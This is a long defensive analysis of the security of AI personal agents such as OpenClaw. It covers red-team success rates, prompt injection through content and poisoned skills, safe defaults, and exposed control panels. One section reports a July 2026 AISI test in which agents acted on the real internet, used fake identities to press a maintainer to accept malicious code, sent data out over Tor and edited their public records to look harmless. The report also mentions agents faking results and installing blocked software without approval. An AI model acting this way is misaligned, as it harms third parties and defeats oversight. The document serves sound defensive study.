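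The 205 cases fall into 13 categories, which roughly follow the course of a break-in. Before the break-in, an attacker gathers information (reconnaissance) and prepares tools (resource development). The next categories are initial access, execution of malicious code, persistence, privilege escalation and defence evasion. Inside the system, the attacker steals credentials, explores it (discovery), moves to other machines on the network (lateral movement) and collects data. Finally, the attacker sends the data out (exfiltration) and does damage, such as deleting files (impact).

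| System | Model | All 205 cases | Reconnaissance | Credential access | Lateral movement | Exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxClaw | Not named | 33 (16%) | 50% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 mini | 40 (20%) | 71% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| OpenClaw | Kimi-K2.5 | 50 (24%) | 86% | 29% | 8% | 20% |
| ArkClaw | Not named | 61 (30%) | 50% | 21% | 8% | 13% |
| KimiClaw | Kimi-K2.5 | 84 (41%) | 100% | 14% | 67% | 0% |
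| AutoClaw | GLM-4.6V | 102 (50%) | 93% | 57% | 25% | 13% |
| QClaw | Claude Sonnet 4 | 113 (55%) | 100% | 86% | 67% | 80% |

Every system was weak at refusing to gather information. Attacks in the discovery category, which the table leaves out, succeeded in 48 to 83 per cent of cases. The systems differed much more in the later stages of an attack. Privilege escalation succeeded most often against AutoClaw, in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent each for MaxClaw and ArkClaw. Reconnaissance, discovery and defence evasion accounted for 26 of MaxClaw's 33 failures.

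Some of these "attacks" are things an owner might reasonably ask for, such as a list of the computer's network connections. One of AutoClaw's typical failures in the execution category was running several commands that only print test words on the screen. A high rate in the early categories therefore doesn't mean the assistant did much harm. Running such a command may be a real problem if a stranger's web page prompted it, but most of the published examples don't show who made the request.

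The evaluation doesn't explain how success was judged or how many times each case was run. It mentions more than 1,200 rounds of interaction. Running each case once on six systems would take 1,230, so repetition was probably rare. The evaluation also concludes that an agent is riskier than its model alone. That is plausible, since a model without tools can't run commands, but it reports no results for the models alone.

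Its advice on where to add defences is less reliable. The paper groups the categories into stages, such as tool execution, and gives an attack success rate for each stage. These rates are just totals of the category results, and most categories count towards more than one stage, so they don't show where an attack got through. The stage table also wrongly lists 17 successes out of 84 for QClaw at tool execution. The category counts add up to 47, or 56 per cent, so the claim that QClaw protects this stage well is based on an error.

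### How much a few runs can tell

QClaw failed 12 of its 14 credential cases, or 86 per cent. With so few cases, another 14 of the same kind could easily have given a different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with the result.

The simplest method uses the standard error, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. Here the standard error is 0.094. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.857 gives a range from 67 to 104 per cent, but a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

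The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. If the true rate were 60 per cent, the standard error would be 0.131, and 0.60 + 1.96 × 0.131 is about 0.857, the observed rate. If it were 96 per cent, the standard error would be 0.052, and 0.96 − 1.96 × 0.052 is also about 0.857. The interval runs from about 60 to 96 per cent. QClaw very probably fails most cases like these, but 14 cases are too few to tell whether it fails three in five or nearly all of them.

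An attack that fails in every trial may still have a substantial success rate. KimiClaw blocked all 15 exfiltration cases, which the evaluation describes as an effective barrier. If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 15 trials, this gives an upper bound of about 20 per cent, so KimiClaw's result is compatible with data getting out in almost one case in five.

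It takes about 300 trials without a success to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of trials can show that an assistant has no flaws.

The same formula gives the number of runs needed for the regression test. If an attack works 5 per cent of the time and the fix does nothing, there is a 36 per cent chance that the attack will fail in all of 20 runs. With 60 runs, the chance of missing the flaw falls to about 5 per cent.

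As with prompt injection, low success rates add up over repeated attempts. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of success has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. But an average of 1 per cent can also mean that one installation in 100 always falls for the attack and the rest never do. In that case, an attacker gains nothing by repeating it against the same installation. Testers can tell the two cases apart by repeating the attack on several installations. If it always works on one, they should find out how that installation differs from the others.

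Running 14 test cases ten times each produces 140 results but still covers only 14 ideas for an attack. A confidence interval that treats those results as 140 independent trials would be too narrow. Even a correct interval applies only to attacks like those in the test, not to kinds of attack that nobody thought of.

### The same model in two harnesses

OpenClaw and KimiClaw both ran on Kimi-K2.5, so comparing them holds the model fixed. Lateral movement succeeded in 1 of 12 cases (8.33 per cent) in OpenClaw and 8 of 12 (66.67 per cent) in KimiClaw. The Wilson intervals are about 1 to 35 per cent and 39 to 86 per cent, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. KimiClaw also failed six of the 12 execution cases, while OpenClaw failed none.

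The software around a model can therefore change the risk greatly, and a provider's safety results for the model don't establish how safe an assistant built on it will be. The gap is especially striking because KimiClaw passes its requests to an OpenClaw gateway.

The comparison can't show which part of KimiClaw is responsible. The evaluation suggests deeper tool use, better continuation of long tasks and more permissive rules as possible causes, but it didn't test them separately. KimiClaw's web terminal, its version of OpenClaw, its instructions to the model and the machine it ran on could all matter too. If a test machine can't reach any others, lateral movement will fail even if the agent attempts it.

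Although KimiClaw did worse than OpenClaw on some other tests, it failed none of the 15 exfiltration cases, while OpenClaw on the same model failed three. A difference that small could be due to chance, but it could also be because KimiClaw's website blocks messages that mention certain sensitive files before they reach the agent. To separate these causes, testers would have to run both assistants on the same machine and then add KimiClaw's features one at a time.

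### Attacks by the user and attacks through content

Chen and colleagues keep two kinds of attacker apart. In 1,878 of DTap's tests, the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful. In another 1,998, the user makes an ordinary request and a third party hides a malicious goal in an email, a tool's description or a skill. A further 2,806 ordinary tasks measure whether the agent is still useful. Some of the attack success rates were:

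| Agent and model | Attacks by the user | Attacks through content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 28.9% | 17.7% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 38.6% | 35.6% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9% | 25.2% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 47.9% | 55.7% |

Google's agent did worst against attacks through content, while OpenClaw with DeepSeek did worst against attacks by its own user. A single combined rate would hide this difference. The operator of a live service needs both rates. Someone who runs a private copy for themselves has more use for the rate for attacks through content, because an owner who wants to misuse the assistant can remove its restrictions.

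Malicious text in a skill or a tool's description worked more often than malicious text in an email or web page. Agents seem to treat what their owner has installed as more trustworthy, which fits the success of poisoned skills on ClawHub. OpenClaw resisted malicious tool descriptions much better than the OpenAI and Google agents did.

The two GPT-5.2 rows also compare harnesses, with far more tests than the comparison between OpenClaw and KimiClaw. OpenClaw did better, by 20 points against attacks from users and 11 points against attacks from content. But the researchers developed the attacks on a stand-in agent, such as OpenAI's SDK with GPT-5.1. The attacks may suit that harness better, which would make OpenClaw look safer than it is.

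The percentages also depend on how the researchers developed the attacks. Almost all the agents refused the malicious goals when given them in plain words, so a test made up of plain requests would have passed nearly every agent. The high rates appeared only after an automated attacker had up to ten rounds to improve each attack against the stand-in, and people had picked good examples from those that worked. The figure of 59.6 per cent therefore overstates the chance that an ordinary malicious request will succeed. Attacks adapted to OpenClaw could succeed more often than that, but nobody adapted these.

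Tests of this kind assume a user who intends harm, so they can't show how many real users do. If a system has a million users and 60 per cent of attacks succeed, one attempt each by one user in 100 would lead to 6,000 successful attacks, while one attempt each by one user in 100,000 would lead to six. The operator of a live service can estimate the share of users who attempt attacks from its monitoring, but nobody can do so for private copies.

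### Shipped settings and hardened settings

Testing the shipped settings shows what happens to owners who change nothing, and testing with every optional protection switched on shows how well the product can currently protect them.

Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, tested 12 open-source agents that search for security flaws by attacking a target system. They hardened the default configuration by switching on any optional sandbox and guardrails, replacing default passwords and wiping the agents' working environments between jobs. Three of the agents had no sandbox to switch on. The attacker controlled only the target system, but with ten of the 12 agents this was enough to take over the computer of the person running the agent.

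The attacks succeeded even though the researchers had switched on extra protections, so the developers can't blame careless owners for the result. The shipped versions are unlikely to be safer, although an extra protection can occasionally introduce a new vulnerability. If the attacks had failed, ordinary owners would have learned very little from the results, because many of them never switch the protections on.

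The most useful approach is to run the same cases on both the shipped settings and the hardened ones. Suppose an attack succeeds in 12 of 20 runs on the shipped settings and three of 20 on the hardened ones, while the number of ordinary tasks completed falls from 19 to 14. The developers can then choose what to ship knowing roughly what the protections prevent and how much they interfere with ordinary tasks.

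Approval prompts complicate testing, because the testers have to decide what the pretend owner clicks. They can run the test once with an owner who approves everything and once with one who refuses anything unexpected. Most real owners will be somewhere in between.

### When a result expires

A test result describes one combination of model, harness, skills and settings. In the April evaluation, changing OpenClaw's model from GPT-5.4 mini to Kimi-K2.5 raised the total number of successful attacks from 40 to 50. Successful credential access attacks rose from none to four of 14, but successful discovery attacks fell from 16 to 14 of 29. Because a new model can change results in different directions across categories, it requires a complete new test. A provider may also update a hosted model without changing its name, and running a small set of test cases every week can detect this.

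A new or updated skill needs a narrower test that covers whatever the skill lets the assistant read or do. If a skill gives email access to an assistant that could previously read only web pages, none of the old results cover an attack by email. After a change to the harness or its settings, testers should rerun the cases at the affected trust boundary, along with a small general set to check for unexpected effects.

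Until someone tests a fork itself, the upstream test results are only a prediction of how it will behave. The prediction may be good if the fork's maintainer changed only the logo, but it is poor if they added tools or removed a filter. The upstream developers can't tell which applies to a fork they have never seen. They can, however, publish their results with the exact version, model, settings, skills and date, so that the fork's users can see how far their copy differs.

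### When the test itself does harm

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for the British government. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The agents had live internet access, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It wanted to measure the most the models could do under conditions like those of a capable human attacker.

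In ten of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

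The counts imply that Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. That is not a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because an agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that agents in later runs found and used. Wiping the test machines between runs would not have removed these.

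AISI gives several reasons why the agents went out of bounds. They were persistent, and some had a misconfigured prompt that made the task appear to have no permitted solution. But others went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to stay off real systems or leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models.

AISI had given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network, but found the result "entirely unsurprising" given the disabled classifiers. The criticism is fair, particularly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test earlier that month. AISI says it did not anticipate the kind of behaviour or its severity, and admits it was too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted with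 weaker models.

A clear instruction would probably have helped, but only if it was true. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a separate incident at Anthropic in which the prompt wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Claude treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise. Testers should therefore tell the agent what is out of bounds and also make those things unreachable.

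Most tests of an assistant should run without an internet connection. The testers can supply simulated services, as DTap does, and local copies of any software the agent needs. If a test can't work without an outside connection, someone should have to justify each address the agent is allowed to reach. All accounts, passwords and personal data in the test should be fake. Testers should also check that the task has a permitted solution and let the agent report that it hasn't found one.

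The testers' own computers need protection too. Pasquini and colleagues recommend designing the system as if the model were malicious, so that the model can do little damage if an attacker fools it or it makes a mistake. An agent that attacks a hostile target should run on a machine with nothing valuable on it and no route to the rest of the network.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Such monitoring should use records that the agent can't change, because in the July runs an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

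Testers should decide before the first run what will make them stop. Reasonable triggers are any attempt to reach an address outside the permitted list, to message a person who isn't part of the test, or to hide what the agent has done. The person watching needs authority to stop every run with the same set-up, since the cause may affect all of them. AISI did this well, ending all the runs and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. It then searched the other transcripts and found more cases.

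After an incident, the testers should warn the people affected, as AISI did with GitHub's help, and let outsiders examine the cause. AISI plans a review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved. That requires the original prompts, settings and logs, so testers should save these before cleaning up the machines.

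## Safe defaults and how far they reach

People who install an assistant and start chatting have accepted all its default settings, usually without knowing what they are. Safe defaults protect these people without requiring them to learn about security. The same defaults also protect the users of many derivatives, because a developer who copies the code copies its default settings too. The instructions carry over as well. *Docker*, a page in the documentation for the derivative CoderClaw, appears to be OpenClaw's guide with the name changed, and it also presents Docker as optional.

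The evidence that people leave settings alone is mostly indirect. In February 2026, SecurityWeek wrote that the obvious advice, to update OpenClaw and configure it carefully by hand, wasn't working. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, which sells a more restricted kind of agent, told R&D World that he thinks most users don't take the time to set up a sandbox, but he gave no figures.

Rao's *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care* found that 39.5 per cent of the control panels exposed to the internet still had the name Clawdbot in their web page titles and 38.5 per cent had Moltbot, although the project had dropped both names by the end of January. The page title shows the project's name when the owner last installed or updated the software, so 78 per cent of these owners were behind, though perhaps by only a week or two. Owners who expose a control panel to the internet may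 also be less careful than most.

### Eight safe defaults

| Default | Threat it addresses | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Local-only network access | Strangers who scan the internet for control panels | The owner needs a tunnel or private network to open the panel from elsewhere |
| Required login | People and programs that do reach the panel | A password or token to store and to enter on each device |
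| Sandboxed tools | Injected commands and malicious skills that go after the owner's files | Extra software to install, and tasks that fail because the sandbox lacks something |
| Least privilege | Damage from any attack that gets through | The owner has to grant access for each new kind of task |
| Approval for irreversible actions | Unwanted payments, messages and deletions, including the agent's own mistakes | Interruptions, and tasks that wait until the owner answers |
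| Pinned and checked skills | Poisoned skills, and malicious updates to good ones | Slower fixes, and some harmless skills blocked |
| Signed updates | Altered copies of a release | Almost none, though each fork has to manage its own signing key |
| Logging | Attacks that nobody notices or can reconstruct | Disk space, and another copy of private conversations to protect |

Local-only access to the control panel is a minor inconvenience for most OpenClaw owners, because they talk to the assistant through chat apps and rarely need the panel when they are out. But this restriction can fail without the owner noticing. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that Docker sends traffic to published ports through its own forwarding rules, so a firewall that seems to block the panel may not block it.

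A required login protects the owner only if the software checks it properly. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.2 skipped the check of a user's device if a login token was present, without confirming that the token was correct. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. OpenClaw's shared token also gives full control of the gateway, so an owner can't use it to give a family member limited access.

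Sandboxing limits what the agent can do. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the standard sandbox has no network connection, works in a separate folder by default, and lacks Node, a program that some skills need. An owner who wants help with existing documents has to give the sandbox access to them, which also exposes them to an attack. A middle setting puts group chats in the sandbox but runs the owner's main chat directly on the computer. This helps against a hostile group member, but not against a malicious web page that the agent opens in the main chat.

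OpenClaw offers a strict, least-privilege configuration that owners can copy. It keeps the gateway local, leaves the agent with messaging tools, and blocks commands, file access and automation. Owners can then restore tools for each agent they trust. An assistant set up this way can't do much of what people install OpenClaw for, which is presumably why the configuration isn't the default. But only owners who already worry about security are likely to look for it.

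Approval rules also help when there is no attacker. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a user who asks the assistant to organise and archive old emails. The assistant classifies many of them as expired and deletes them without asking. A prompt before deletion would help, but moving the emails to a bin for 30 days would also help, without interrupting the user. Developers should make actions reversible where they can and keep prompts for those they can't reverse, such as payments.

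Pinning a skill means keeping one version until the owner chooses another. Checking a skill is harder because scanners disagree. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 skill submissions to ClawHub, in which over 80 per cent of the flagged skills were detected by only one of three scanners. All three agreed on 0.69 per cent. If these are shares of the flagged skills, a marketplace that blocked only skills flagged by all three scanners would block about seven of every 1,000 flagged. One that blocked every skill flagged by any scanner would block all 1,000, including the harmless ones.

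A program can check a signature without asking the user anything, so there is little reason to leave that check off. The check can't detect malicious code that was signed with the developers' own account. Logs help investigators after an incident, but an agent that runs commands directly on the owner's computer may be able to delete them, so the assistant should send a copy somewhere the agent can't change or delete it.

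### What OpenClaw's defaults were and are

OpenClaw describes its defaults as "conservative", which is fair for who can reach the assistant but not for what the assistant can do once someone reaches it.

| Setting | Early 2026 | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The owner's computer only | The same on an ordinary computer, but all network connections in a detected container |
| Login | Required for outside access by March | Required by default, with a token generated during set-up even for local use |
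| Sandbox | Optional | Off unless the owner turns it on |

Published accounts of OpenClaw's default network setting conflict. Techzine, reporting research by the security ratings company SecurityScorecard, wrote that OpenClaw listens by default on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network connection the machine has. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* described a local-only default in January, as did a Datawhale tutorial in March. The tutorial added that the gateway won't start with outside access unless the owner has configured a login. OpenClaw's current documentation matches the Censys and Datawhale accounts.

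Containers may explain part of the conflict. A program that listens only locally inside a container is unreachable from outside it, so OpenClaw uses 0.0.0.0 when it detects a container and the owner hasn't chosen a setting. In May, OpenClaw (2026) extended this default to machines rented from the cloud host Fly. *Network Security*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, also describes 0.0.0.0 as a last resort when the local address doesn't work.

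Most likely, ordinary installations were local-only throughout, while some cloud installations were not. Scanners find only machines that respond to outside connections, so a company that studies exposed installations will mostly see ones that listen on every network interface, whatever the default is.

The login rule has become stricter. Zheng and colleagues report that earlier versions exempted requests from the owner's computer, which contributed to the one-click takeover. The sandbox default has changed much less. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (31 January 2026) already called the sandbox optional and said that tools run on the owner's computer when it is off.

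Commands also run without approval by default. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about user experience, and a later version of the documentation calls it OpenClaw's chosen default for trusted personal assistants. The choice is reasonable if only the owner's words can influence the agent, but once the agent reads a web page, the text on that page can influence it too. Zheng and colleagues cite a test of 47 adversarial scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections had an average defence rate of 17 per cent.

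### Counting the exposed installations

In January, a researcher found hundreds of exposed control panels, and several companies then scanned the internet for more. Their counts range from 21,639 to almost half a million, but the companies measured different things. MITRE later investigated the January case.

Censys published the lowest count. The highest appears in Claw Times, which relays a VentureBeat interview with Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks. Cruz cites a figure from the ratings company Bitsight in *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*.

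Several headlines drew on one live dashboard, described in SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* reported an early total. A few days later, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a much higher one. Penligent traces an even later claim to the same dashboard.

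CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) reports a new search of Censys data. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* takes its total from a public list called the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard.

| Count | Date in 2026 | Source of the data | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | 31 January | Censys | Control panels with either of the two older names in the page title |
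| Over 30,000 | 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Installations observed during the whole period |
| 40,214 | About 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Exposed installations, with control panels on 28,663 internet addresses |
| Over 135,000 | 12 February | SecurityScorecard | Exposed installations, from a later total |
| Over 220,000 | Later, no exact date | SecurityScorecard | The live dashboard total, as relayed by others |
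| 63,070 | 31 March | Censys | Services identified as OpenClaw on four ports and scanned since 30 March |
| Almost 500,000 | During the RSAC 2026 conference | Censys | Unclear, because the report doesn't give the search terms |
| 250,586 | No date given | Exposure Watchboard | Installations listed as reachable from the internet |

Censys searched in January for "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control", so it missed panels that already had the name OpenClaw. Those panels made up 22 per cent of the total in Rao's later data. If their share had been as high on 31 January, the full count would have been about 27,700. It was probably lower, because the new name was only a day or two old.

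Maor's figure is much harder to explain because it is almost eight times the CyberDesserts count, although both came from Censys. Maor said the total had been 230,000 a week earlier, and it seems unlikely that owners exposed another quarter of a million installations in that time. He may have used broader search terms or counted several records for one machine. Nobody can repeat the count without the search terms, so it is the weakest basis for an estimate.

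Most of the panels Censys saw in January still required a token, so an exposed installation isn't necessarily open to everyone. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4 per cent of the installations it observed as vulnerable to remote command execution, which is a more useful figure for deciding whom to warn. But a stolen token or a new login flaw could put the others at risk too.

The counts don't establish a trend either. CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by roughly 53 per cent in six weeks. Comparing the January and March counts from Censys would suggest that exposure almost tripled. Neither comparison is reliable, because the first uses two different scanners and the second uses two different searches. A sound comparison would repeat one published search at regular intervals. CyberDesserts also points out that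 when an owner closes the port, the assistant disappears from the count but keeps all its permissions.

These counts are not a reliable guide to how many people changed the network default. R&D World gives OpenClaw 2 million weekly users in February, so 135,000 exposed installations would be about 7 per cent if each user had one. But some of those installations were exposed without anyone changing a setting, because they ran in containers, and other installations may have been set to accept outside connections but stayed hidden behind a home router.

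### Failing open and failing closed

A security check can pass, fail or break before it finishes. When the check doesn't pass, a system that lets the action go ahead fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed.

GCVE's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) records a security check that failed open. In OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, a failed security scan didn't stop a plug-in from being installed. The owner saw a warning but could continue anyway. The flaw is rated medium, 5.1 out of 10 on the newer severity scale, partly because an attack works only if someone continues past the warning. CISA listed no known exploitation in April.

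Failing open, which means allowing an installation when its scan breaks, is riskier if attackers can cause the breakdowns. Suppose that owners install 10,000 plug-ins, ten of which are malicious, and 2 per cent of scans break at random. Blocking every plug-in whose scan breaks would stop about 200 installations, with only about a one in five chance that any were malicious, so failing open can look sensible. But an attacker may be able to build a plug-in that crashes the scanner. If all ten malicious plug-ins do this, about 210 scans break, one in 21 of them on a malicious plug-in, and failing open lets all ten through.

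The release notes for the fix (OpenClaw, 2026) show that some installations had gone ahead after a scan failed, and others after a scan found dangerous code. OpenClaw now blocks installation in both cases unless the owner adds a command option with "dangerously" in its name. A fault in the scanner can therefore also block harmless plug-ins, including one that contains an urgent fix.

The sandbox had a similar problem. In an earlier version, OpenClaw ran a command on the owner's computer if the settings specified the sandbox but sandboxing was off. Since the March release, a command explicitly set to run in the sandbox fails if there isn't one. Commands still run directly on the owner's computer if the owner hasn't chosen a setting, so the change protects only owners who have chosen the sandbox.

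Failing closed isn't right for every check. If the disk is full and the assistant can't log a restaurant search, most owners would rather get the answer without a log than get no answer. A missing log is a better reason to stop a payment. Whether to fail closed should depend on what happens if the action turns out to be malicious and whether anyone can undo it.

### Approval prompts and automatic modes

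People may stop reading approval prompts if every one so far has been harmless. The plug-in flaw depended on owners continuing past a visible warning, and Anthropic has warned of prompt fatigue among users of its own coding agent. Neither example shows how often people approve something they should have refused.

Even a careful owner might get into the habit of approving every request. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the owner will see a malicious one about every 250 days, and approving everything will be correct on all the other days.

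Asking the owner for approval less often could stop more attacks. Suppose an owner properly reads 10 per cent of prompts when there are 40 a day, but 80 per cent when there are two. The 40 prompts cover every harmful action, while the two cover only irreversible ones, which make up 70 per cent of harmful actions. If the owner refuses every harmful request they read, the 40 prompts stop 10 per cent of harmful actions and the two prompts stop 56 per cent. These percentages are guesses, but a developer could measure how often owners read prompts properly by sending harmless test requests that an attentive owner should refuse.

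Prompts also delay work when the owner is away. OpenClaw's March release extended the deadline for answering them to 30 minutes. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight will either find the agent waiting in the morning or turn the prompts off.

In automatic modes, a classifier approves most actions instead of the owner. Friendly Fire fooled such modes in two coding agents, so a classifier can also approve actions it should have blocked. A sandbox is a better replacement for prompts because it limits what any command can reach, and the owner sets it up once instead of answering 40 prompts a day.

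### Settings and built-in constraints

The owner, or anyone who writes installation instructions, can undo a safe default with one line. For example, the quick-start script from E2B, which hosts OpenClaw in isolated cloud machines, turns on a less secure login option, turns off the check that each browser belongs to an approved device, and opens the gateway to the network. People who run the script may never see that OpenClaw's developers put "dangerously" in the name of the setting that turns off the device check.

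E2B kept the token, and an isolated cloud machine contains none of the owner's personal files unless someone puts them there, so the risk is smaller than running the same commands on a home computer. But the script prints a web address that contains the token, so the token can end up in the browser's history or a shared screenshot.

OpenClaw now ignores the device setting where it remains in old configurations, so browsers have to go through the normal approval. Anyone who copied that line from a script gets the protection back by updating. The documentation lists 15 other settings with "dangerously" in their names that still work, and the developers could consider disabling those that few people need.

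To undo a built-in constraint, a repackager has to find the check in the code, change it, test the result and repeat the change whenever an update conflicts with it. The first change might take minutes with an AI coding tool, but if each weekly update takes 20 minutes to merge, the merging takes about 17 hours a year. Changing a setting takes a few seconds. The extra work will put off someone who only wanted a simpler installer, but not someone who sells an unrestricted assistant.

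Leaving a capability out is an even stronger safeguard, because anyone who forks the code has to write it themselves. Controls on a provider's servers, such as a hosted model's trained refusals, are the hardest to get around, because people who fork the code can't change them and have to switch to another model to avoid them.

Built-in constraints prevent an owner with an unusual but legitimate need from making an exception, and that owner may stay on an old version that lacks later security fixes. Developers should therefore build in only those protections that almost nobody has a good reason to remove. Device approval seems to qualify, but a compulsory sandbox with no network connection wouldn't, because many ordinary tasks need network access.

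### Whether strict defaults drive users to looser forks

If the official version becomes too inconvenient, users may switch to a fork with fewer protections and slower updates. Li and colleagues give some support for this worry, arguing that the features that made OpenClaw easy for non-technical people, such as broad access to the computer and an open skill marketplace, also caused its worst vulnerabilities. None of the eight agent platforms they compared combined local use with the security large companies expect. This suggests that strictness and convenience are hard to combine, but it doesn't show that users leave when defaults tighten.

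Greyling's account in R&D World comes closer to showing that. An employee asked Claude Code to install an application that the company had blocked, and the agent installed it without an administrator's approval. But this is a single second-hand story, and the restriction was the company's, not the assistant's.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Li and colleagues found that OpenClaw's derivatives mostly changed its security, how it runs commands and where it runs. Some of those changes made it stricter, as in SeClaw and TrustClaw, so looser protection isn't the only reason people make forks. OpenClaw's growth on GitHub did slow in spring, to under 1,000 new stars a day, though stars measure interest better than use. The release that blocked unscanned plug-ins can't have started the slowdown, which began around 24 March, a week before that release.

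Stricter defaults can reduce harm even if some users leave for a looser fork. Suppose that attackers compromise 2 per cent of installations a year under the current defaults, 0.5 per cent under stricter ones and 5 per cent on the fork. With 100,000 users, the current defaults lead to 2,000 compromises a year. If 10 per cent of users move to the fork because of the stricter defaults, the total falls to 950, with 450 compromises among those who stay and 500 among those who leave. At these rates, the stricter defaults do more harm than good only if more than a third of users leave. Developers could estimate how many users leave by comparing downloads of the official version and the main forks before and after a change.

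They can also make strict settings easier to use, so that fewer people want to leave them. Zheng and colleagues provide a skill that applies several security settings for people without technical knowledge, so they don't have to edit a configuration file. But any skill that can tighten security settings could also loosen them. Building the protection into the installer would reach the same people without giving a skill that power.
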